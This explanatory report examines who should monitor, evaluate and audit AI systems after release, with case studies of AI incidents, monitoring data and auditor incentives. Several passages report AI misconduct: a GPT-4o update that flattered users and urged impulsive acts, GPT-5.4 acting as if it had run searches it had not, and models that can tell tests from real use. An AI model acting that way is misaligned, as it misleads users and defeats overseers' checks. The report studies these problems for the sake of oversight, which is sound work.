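# Who should evaluate and audit AI systems after release, and what makes their reports lead to action

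## The tasks to be divided and the institutions that could do them

Oversight of deployed AI means watching, testing and correcting AI systems after people have begun to use them. A deployed system includes the model, the safeguards around it and the product through which people reach it. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system (the "provider" in European Union law). The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or an employer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

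Governments and companies are now deciding who should do this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, reviewed the competing proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). They include independent audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models against set requirements, a single testing organisation, a government office that approves systems before release, and outside experts stationed inside the companies.

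### Why testing before release is not enough

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's test suites and in a small user trial, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and it launched the update because trial users had responded well. By 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, usage data and feedback showed that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. This account comes from OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledges that the company overruled the testers.

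The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It followed five major updates since the model's launch the previous May, so people were no longer using the system that was first released. They were also using it differently. A year earlier, OpenAI had seen much less reliance on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and had not made it a primary focus. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that changes like these can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

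Better tests narrow the gap between how a model behaves in testing and how it behaves after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in those replies and, after release, compared the count with the model's behaviour in real use. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, it scored 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts.

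One forecast was still far too low. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The team estimates that a perfect match would have cut its largest error to about 2.5 times, so developers can close part of the gap by making the simulation more realistic.

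Other parts are harder to remove. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may also not trigger faults that come with a new tool or ability. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more over one model's life than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during that time make the comparison less clear.

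Models can also often tell a test from real use. In the same study, a language model used as a detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when tested will look safer than it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the same gap among the field's persistent problems.

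Someone has to plan how a system will be monitored before it is released. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and operating conditions may be permanently lost if nobody collects it from the start. A count of forty errors, for example, means little without a record of how often people used the system. Medicine has a long tradition of such follow-up, yet *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

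### Evaluation, audit, monitoring and reports

An evaluation is any structured test or measurement of what a system or an organisation does. In April 2026, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

An audit is an evaluation against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, though CDT judges its scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, held in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that audits need criteria for both the system and the auditor. Some evaluators decline to call themselves auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to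 claim it had audited anything.

Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use, such as OpenAI's two days of watching usage data after the GPT-4o update. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any type of measurement after a system goes into operation, which would include most audits of live systems. Participants in the workshops behind the study asked how monitoring and auditing differ. In practice, an audit has to reach a verdict, while monitoring can continue indefinitely without one.

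People who find a problem use reports to tell those who should know. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm (laws differ on whether near misses count). For example, a hospital might tell a regulator that a scan-reading tool missed a stroke and the patient went untreated. A flaw report, sent to the developer, describes a fault in its system, whether or not the fault has caused harm. A researcher might report that a certain request makes a chatbot reveal other users' data. Practitioners at the workshops were unsure where to send reports about a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security holes.

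### First, second and third parties

A first-party evaluation comes from the organisation that built or runs the system. A second-party evaluation comes from a customer or business partner, or from a contractor working for one. A third-party evaluation comes from a body outside the developer and its customers, whether the developer hired it, the state appointed it or it acts uninvited. For example, a bank that examines a credit-scoring model before buying it is a second party, and a university group that probes the same model through a public website is a third party.

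Writers on auditing use these labels differently, and they disagree most about firms that the developer pays. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls such firms second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them external auditors. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party can be another team in the same organisation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes the dispute over hired consultants and adds that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit, however effective it is.

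The wide sense of "third party" allows paid firms, state inspectors and uninvited researchers to be compared together. But the label does not show who chose and paid the evaluator, so anyone who reads "third-party audit" in a company's announcement has to find that out separately.

### Seven tasks

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, split an audit into three steps: developing the method and rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. They set aside what follows an audit, such as disclosure and enforcement, and treat the audit of the auditor as a separate exercise. For a system already in use, the whole job comes to seven tasks:

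1. Setting criteria: deciding what counts as a fault and how to measure it.
2. Noticing problems: picking up the first signs that something is wrong.
3. Collecting evidence: running tests, obtaining records, interviewing staff.
4. Judging the evidence: deciding whether the system meets the criteria.
5. Publishing the result: telling the people who rely on the system.
6. Compelling a remedy: making the developer or deployer correct the fault, and confirming that the correction worked.
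7. Checking the checkers: inspecting the evaluators' work and their ties to the organisations they evaluate.

How the first task is done can determine the result of the fourth. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has settled which kind of fairness the system must meet.

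It is hard to give one institution the job of noticing problems, because the signs appear in different places. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names three sources of information: data on how a model is built into products and used, data on use within each application, and data on impacts and incidents. A developer may have the first kind of data but know little about impacts and incidents. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) accordingly assigns developers to track the system's stability and any drift in its performance, and the organisations that adopt a clinical tool to check its safety in their own workflow.

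The nine American regimes that Stein and colleagues studied in older industries divide the tasks in different ways. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every step. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, operators help collect the evidence and public bodies judge it.

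In a recent AI example, the developer collected the evidence and an outside organization judged it. Anthropic wrote a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed its section on the risks of automating research and development. The reviewers assessed whether the report gave adequate information, whether its reasoning held up and whether they agreed with each claim. Some relevant evidence was not public. METR had seen part of it in other collaborations but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reviewer who relies on the developer's selection of evidence can test the argument but may miss evidence the developer left out.

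Having one organization do all the tasks has advantages, especially speed. OpenAI noticed, judged and reversed its sycophantic update within days, and an outside body could not easily have acted as fast. But OpenAI had also dismissed its own testers' doubts before launch. Dividing the tasks among institutions guards against such a decision, though a finding can stall when one institution hands it to another. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised this worry, asking, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

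The seventh task has an established model in finance, where public oversight bodies inspect the accounting firms that audit companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the authority to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who would oversee the auditors in the White House agreement. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments.

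### Six candidates and five properties

Six kinds of institution could do some of these tasks: developers, deployers, auditors hired by the developer, auditors appointed by the state, public bodies, and independent researchers together with civil society (including journalists and advocacy groups). Public bodies here means government institutions that set rules, evaluate systems or oversee those who do.

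Which tasks suit an institution depends on five properties. Independence is freedom from pressure to reach a favourable finding, especially through how the evaluator is chosen and paid. Access is what the evaluator may inspect. It ranges from the public product alone (black-box) through partial inside information (grey-box) to the model's internals (white-box), and can include company records and staff. Competence is the skill to do the evaluation, and capacity is the staff, money and computing power to do it often enough. Stein and colleagues use these four properties, calling capacity "resources", in a three-step logic for choosing auditors. A fifth property, the power to compel a remedy, is also needed because a sound finding does not by itself fix the problem.

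The table combines their comparison with the access levels that Vadlamani and colleagues assign. It also adds deployers and the power to compel.

| Institution | Independence | Access | Competence | Capacity | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low; private interests | White-box | Knows the product | Directly available | Can change the system itself |
| Deployer | Mixed; chose the tool | Its own use and outcomes | Knows the setting | Varies widely | Can stop using or paying |
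| Hired auditor | At risk; leniency can win repeat work | Usually grey-box | Specialist | Flexible | Can withhold approval |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Better; quality can win reappointment | Depends on mandate and clearance | Specialist | Slower, through tendering | Depends on the appointing body |
| Public body | High, under public scrutiny | Grey- or white-box, by mandate | Has to build it | Inflexible | Orders or fines where law allows |
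| Researchers and civil society | High, subject to funding | Usually black-box | Uneven, sometimes deep | Usually small | Publicity only |

These are tendencies, and Stein and colleagues describe their own ratings as idealised. They note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, such as also doing consulting work. Their case studies record who audits in each industry but do not directly measure how well the audits work. Still, no row is strong in every column. The developer sees the most and has the most to lose from a bad finding, while outside researchers and ordinary users find failures that controlled tests never produced.

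### Cases that strain the definitions

A developer may let in an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement. In November 2026, OpenAI opened its systems to four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangement, including protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The four are third parties because they are independent of both the developer and its customers. Whether such work is an audit depends on whether it has stated criteria and gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

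An agreement that protects trade secrets is compatible with an audit, since financial auditors read confidential accounts and publish an opinion on them. The work is no longer an audit if the agreement also lets the developer suppress an adverse verdict, because the developer then controls the fifth task, even if the tester performed the third and fourth freely. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

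A laboratory that tests a rival's model is also a third party, unless it has bought the model for its own staff and tests it as a customer. It has ample computing power and expertise that few others have. It will probably have access only to the public product, because few companies would show a competitor their model's internals. Nobody pays it to be lenient, but it gains if the rival looks bad, and two laboratories that test each other may both decide it is safer to be lenient. Independence therefore has to mean more here than freedom from pressure to reach a favourable finding. Stein and colleagues ask for the absence of any conflict of interest, and a competitor does not meet that standard. Its results can still be valuable evidence if it publishes its method and leaves the judgement to someone else.

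A government agency can be a first, second or third party. An agency that tests a chatbot it runs for benefit claimants is a first party, whatever powers it has over other people's systems. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. In that role it is a second party, because it works for the customer. It was a third party when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro after the model's release. The public body's high rating for independence applies only when it is a third party. An agency that has bought a system and built a service on it has reasons to hope the system works. Having a separate office evaluate the system helps only if that office does not answer to the one that bought it.

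## What developers and deployers can see and check themselves

Most of the evidence about a deployed system comes from the organisations that built it or run it, which hold the conversations, error logs and complaints that outsiders would have to request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". But users have sometimes noticed faults weeks before the developer could confirm them.

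### How a developer monitors its own system

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated layers that developers use to check traffic. First, while the user waits, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) screens the request and the reply for content that breaks the company's rules. A slower, more thorough classifier then checks the flagged conversations without keeping the user waiting. Other programs periodically search the pooled logs for problems that the live checks miss, such as one account sending hundreds of slightly different requests for the same dangerous instructions.

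Users report problems separately, through channels such as a thumbs-down button or a bug report, and their complaints can reveal faults that no classifier was built to find. Staff then sort through the alerts and complaints, discard false alarms, grade the rest by severity and pass each one to a team that can deal with it. On Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft lets only authorised employees read flagged prompts, and they must use secured computers and have a manager's approval.

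Anthropic studies its logs with a tool called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a description of each group. To protect privacy, the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The questions need careful wording. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation and can't answer "none", it will name one even when nothing went wrong.

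### What a large volume of traffic reveals

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer that handles 100 million conversations a day will have about 1,000 cases of it daily. An outsider who runs 10,000 random prompts has just under a 10% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000), and would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

Outsiders are much more likely to find the fault if they know which topic to test. If it arises mainly in questions about one drug and affects 1 in 1,000 of those, 10,000 prompts about that drug should produce it about ten times.

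The developer still has to find the 1,000 failures among 100 million conversations. If the live classifier catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations contain the fault. If the slower classifier then keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, staff have about 1,800 conversations to read, 810 of which contain the fault. This assumes that somebody has built a classifier for this fault. A general sample of 250,000 conversations may not help, because it would contain only two or three cases, probably too few for a tool like Insights to report as a group.

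The rate of a single fault can vary widely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. On Google's cloud, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. An outsider who started ten separate conversations in the worst hour would have had a better than 80% chance of encountering the bug, compared with a less than 4% chance in 10,000 conversations on Google's cloud.

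Anthropic had all this traffic, but its users noticed the decline in Claude's responses before the company did. They began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers.

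InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar case with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March 2026, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. It eventually traced the complaints to three separate product changes. One was an instruction to write less, which made the tool's code worse. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

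### What only the deployer sees, and what neither sees

How much a developer sees depends on how people reach its model. Many use it through another company's product, which connects to the model through an interface called an API. OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. It leaves the content out of those logs for customers it has approved for stricter privacy terms, with a few exceptions such as images that may show child sexual abuse. Those customers become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also offers an arrangement in which automated safety checks continue under the stricter terms.

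When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may see even less. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer that OpenAI, which built the models, cannot access the prompts that Azure stores. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that people can retrain such models to produce illegal material and that many organisations do not watch for it.

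| How people reach the model | What the developer sees | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Conversations and complaints, within its privacy rules | The same, since it is the same company |
| API with standard logs | Requests and replies for a limited time | Its users, its product and some of the results |
| API with content left out of logs | Account and usage data, but few conversations | As above, and often the only full record |
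| Another company's cloud | What the host shares, which may exclude all prompts | As above, depending on its own records |
| Downloaded model | Only what others report | Whatever it chooses to record |

The deployer's main advantage is that it can see some of the consequences. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, and one letter gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The developer may never see the letter, and if it does, the dose will look plausible. The hospital can compare the letter with the patient's chart, and it will know if the patient comes back with a bleed. But the hospital may not know that the developer changed the model the week before, or that forty other hospitals have found the same mistake.

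Deployers also can't see everything that happens in their own organisations. Rao and colleagues report that employers may not know which AI tools staff use through personal accounts. Confirming that an answer was right can be slow, expensive or impossible. Pop-up surveys help little, because most people ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

Some harms are invisible to both developers and deployers. If the patient with the wrong dose falls ill months later and goes to a different hospital, nobody may connect the illness to the letter. A hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants is even harder to catch, because each applicant sees only one rejection and the employer never learns how well the rejected people would have done the job. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that finding harms that neither developers nor deployers can detect depends entirely on reports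 from the people affected.

### How often people find what monitors miss

As evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, Sidhu and colleagues also cite the finding that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calculated this figure from Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. In the company's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents. Chen and colleagues link the difference to the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview, and to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. False alarms made up 11.0% of monitors' alerts in the AI services, compared with 3.8% of monitors' alerts in other services and 6.6% of people's reports about the AI services.

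The 38.3% of incidents found by people includes those found by Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. The study does not separate the two, so the figure is not the share that outsiders found. Most of the incidents were also unlike the harms that worry regulators. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance such as slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad outputs.

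Bad outputs are probably harder for monitors to catch. One of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour, but it could not detect false answers. Chen and colleagues note that users often report bad outputs, but their paper gives no separate percentage for them. Their data end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

### A study of 480 incidents

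Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often organisations detect their own failures and whether those that do comply better with the rules. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

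The researchers then used automated text analysis to look for signs that each organisation had met nine requirements from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework. For each requirement that applied, an incident counted as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings brought the other 456 to light. The researchers compared the two groups' compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release. Of the 24 incidents detected internally, 21 (87.5%) counted as at least partially compliant, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of the 456 detected externally.

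That comparison is close to circular. The researchers judged whether an organisation had monitored its system from keywords about monitoring and from how the incident came to light, so an incident that the organisation had detected itself counted as evidence of compliance. The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, where monitoring is one of five items, at 95.8% against 58.1%. Circular coding would produce that pattern, although it may not explain the whole difference.

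Keywords are also a poor substitute for legal judgement. If a company monitored its system well but news reports did not mention it, the analysis would find no evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that their coding cannot replace a legal assessment and call for experts to check it. The sample goes back to 2020, and many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the 5.3% partly measures whether organisations followed rules that did not yet apply to them.

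The database also omits faults that companies found and fixed quietly. If companies had detected 900 faults but only 24 became public, while outsiders detected 456 and all of those became public, companies would account for 5% of detections in the database, when their true share was about two-thirds. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and the small size of the internal group, and they do not claim that monitoring caused the better compliance.

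The study therefore cannot show what share of faults companies miss or how much monitoring improves compliance, but it does show that outsiders revealed hundreds of failures.

### The case for leaving monitoring to the developer

The argument for leaving the work to the developer rests on five premises:

1. The developer sees more of the system's use than anyone else.
2. It knows what it changed and when, so it can trace a fault to its cause.
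3. It can correct the system immediately.
4. Users' conversations are private, and every additional reader adds to the risk of exposure.
5. Faults drive customers away, so the developer wants to find them.

A supporter might conclude from these premises that the developer should monitor its own systems, decide what counts as a fault and tell the public what it finds.

A developer has good reason to monitor its own system because it has a large volume of data, knows what it has changed and controls the system. This case is weaker when a cloud host or a privacy agreement prevents the developer from seeing the traffic, but no outsider can monitor the developer's own apps nearly as well. These advantages allowed OpenAI to reverse its sycophantic update quickly.

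These advantages do not make the developer a fair judge of its own system, because a finding of serious fault may reduce its sales or lead to a lawsuit. An outside reviewer without the developer's technical knowledge may misread a log or mistake a harmless change for a serious one, but the developer can explain the system to the reviewer.

Privacy is a reason for developers to keep raw conversations to themselves, but outsiders can still draw conclusions from them. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations and gave the researchers only aggregate results. It could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

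The researchers in the pilot were not fully independent of Anthropic. The company's staff made the final decision on which results to share, and they edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations they reviewed for each study. The pilot also left out business and API customers. Still, it shows that one organisation can hold the data while another interprets and publishes it.

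Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy paying customers, such as bad code. They have less reason to fix faults that customers enjoy, such as the sycophancy of an OpenAI model that trial users had liked. They have even less when the person harmed is not a customer, such as a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects. Commercial interest also often discourages companies from publishing what they find. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that some have reasons to hide information the public could use.

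In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts in which it admitted mistakes, and supporters can cite these as evidence that developers do publish unflattering information. Anthropic wrote both after weeks of complaints from users, and said in the first that it does not usually share so much technical detail. The accounts show that a company may explain a fault its customers already know about, but they are much weaker evidence that it would disclose one that nobody outside had noticed.

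### What an internal audit team can repair

A company can reduce some of these problems by separating the people who check a system from those who build and sell it. To have any independence, an internal audit team needs to report to someone other than the product's manager, such as a board committee.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, including internal teams that review alerts and investigate. Only four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) clearly described routes for staff to escalate concerns. Anthropic, for example, has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety commitments. Published policies do not show how well these processes and routes work, and a company may have no one auditing the team that investigates incidents. The same caution applies to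 the internal safety teams that six companies have promised under the White House agreement.

A good internal team can do things that few outsiders can. It can read raw logs and interview engineers without negotiating a contract. It can also test the monitoring by planting conversations with known faults. If it plants 200 and 140 reach a human reviewer, the team learns that the system misses about 30% of faults of that kind. It can reopen a sample of dismissed alerts to see whether staff closed them too easily. And it can make sure the company keeps the evidence an investigation will need, including records of who approved which change. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, nobody can use them to investigate a fault discovered after 60.

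The team's authority matters as much as its access. OpenAI might have overruled an audit team that could only advise, as it overruled its expert testers before the sycophantic update. A team with the power to delay a release could have forced the company to test for sycophancy first.

A company's internal team cannot examine conversations the company never receives, or see what happened to the hospital's patient. Its members also depend on the company for their pay and careers, however carefully the company arranges their reporting lines. One participant in the workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Internal auditors can reliably report a fault to their board, but customers and regulators cannot tell what the company has left out as long as it decides which findings to release.

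## Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

An outside auditor can give customers and regulators an assessment that the company's own staff did not write. But in most audit markets the company picks and pays the auditor, and the six companies in the White House agreement have committed to hiring their own. Desai points out that the agreement does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The agreement is also voluntary and, Stan reports, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

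### Why a paying client may get a lenient auditor

The case against letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is that the company will usually prefer one who is likely to write a favourable report, which helps it win customers and satisfy regulators. It can decline to renew the contract of an auditor who disappoints it, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also has room to be lenient, because it decides what to test, which evidence to accept and how serious a fault is. Readers can rarely tell a lenient audit from a strict one, since they cannot see the evidence behind the report. If all of this holds, strict auditors lose clients and lenient ones gain them, even without bribery.

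An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits is not always lenient. A company that fears a disaster may want a strict audit, and changing auditors is inconvenient because the new one has to learn the company's systems. Many auditors also take their professional duties seriously. But Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts can unconsciously bias auditors towards the client.

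A report can be lenient without containing anything false. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and reports a good result. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the major risks lay outside that scope.

Price adds to the pressure because careful audits cost more than careless ones, and buyers who only want the certificate will choose the cheaper option. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut, though established firms also gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals.

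The usual reply is that reputation and liability keep auditors honest, whoever pays them. Clients pay for an audit because other people believe it, so a firm caught approving bad work may lose its other clients and face lawsuits from those who relied on the audit.

### When leniency pays

Whether that reply succeeds depends on the size of the gains and losses. Leniency pays when

gain in renewal chance × future fees > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

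In a made-up example, an auditor has a 90% chance of having its contract renewed if it is lenient and a 60% chance if it is strict, and renewal is worth $2 million. If it is lenient, there is a 5% chance that this will come to light and cost it $5 million. Leniency therefore has an expected gain of (0.9 − 0.6) × $2m = $0.6m and an expected loss of 0.05 × $5m = $0.25m, which leaves the auditor $0.35 million better off on average.

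The table shows how far each term would have to move, with the others unchanged, before strictness paid better.

| Term | Starting value | Strictness pays if it is | Reforms that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in renewal chance | 30 points | Below 12.5 points | Someone other than the auditee selects the auditor |
| Future fees | $2m | Below about $0.83m | Limits on years of service; bans on selling the client other services |
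| Chance of exposure | 5% | Above 12% | Repeat tests by a second team; inspection of auditors' files |
| Cost of exposure | $5m | Above $12m | Legal liability; loss of accreditation or state registration |

A reform may change who pays auditors without changing who chooses them. If developers paid into a common fund but each still chose its own auditor, the renewal gap would stay at 30 points and auditors would have as much incentive to be lenient as before.

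"Future fees" must also include anything else the auditor hopes to get from the client, such as consulting work or a job. For some AI evaluators, the most valuable benefit is access to models. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, which may discourage findings that put those relations at risk. A non-profit that takes no money from a developer can therefore have the same conflict of interest as a firm that does.

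The formula treats the auditor as a single decision-maker. But in a large firm, the partner who manages a client may get most of the benefit from keeping that client, while a scandal would hurt the whole firm.

### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, was both auditor and consultant to Enron, an American energy company that collapsed at the end of 2001. Los Angeles Times' *Andersen’s Reputation in Shreds* quotes an accounting professor who blamed "the allure of the big-money clients". Andersen had destroyed documents about Enron. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice after plea talks broke down (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen’s Fall from Grace*). Clients and partners were already leaving in large numbers when a jury convicted it in June 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the 89-year-old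 firm had ceased to exist (Kellogg School of Management, 2011).

Defenders of reputation can point to the size of that penalty. Researchers at Vanderbilt examined all 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, and linked a loss of confidence in those companies to their choice of auditor, according to the university's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). Investors cared who audited a company, so clients had good reason to leave an auditor that investors no longer trusted.

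Yet the risk of ruin had not prevented Andersen from doing deficient audits. Before Enron, it had paid $512 million to settle lawsuits over a series of them, including one of Waste Management, which in 1998 corrected its past pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion. The charge that ended the firm was for destroying documents, so an auditor that was merely lenient and kept its files could have expected to pay much less.

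Reputation also seems to have been a poor guide to which firms did better audits. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, compared how often the clients of large accounting firms had to restate their accounts, using about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for the clients' size, region and industry, they found no evidence that Andersen's record differed from its rivals'. Restatements include only errors that were discovered, so the study could have missed a real difference. A study of one firm's collapse also can't measure how many audits stayed honest because auditors feared a similar collapse. BYU Marriott School of Business' *BYU Study* reports that former Andersen auditors later outperformed their peers, perhaps because they had seen the consequences of a bad audit, although those who stayed in the profession may have been better auditors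 to begin with.

Andersen's collapse is strong evidence that exposure can ruin an auditor, and that an auditor with a lot to lose can still fail at its job. It cannot show what would have happened if someone other than Enron had chosen the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which changed how auditors of industrial plants were chosen and paid.

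Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off an auditor for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

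The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900).
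- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

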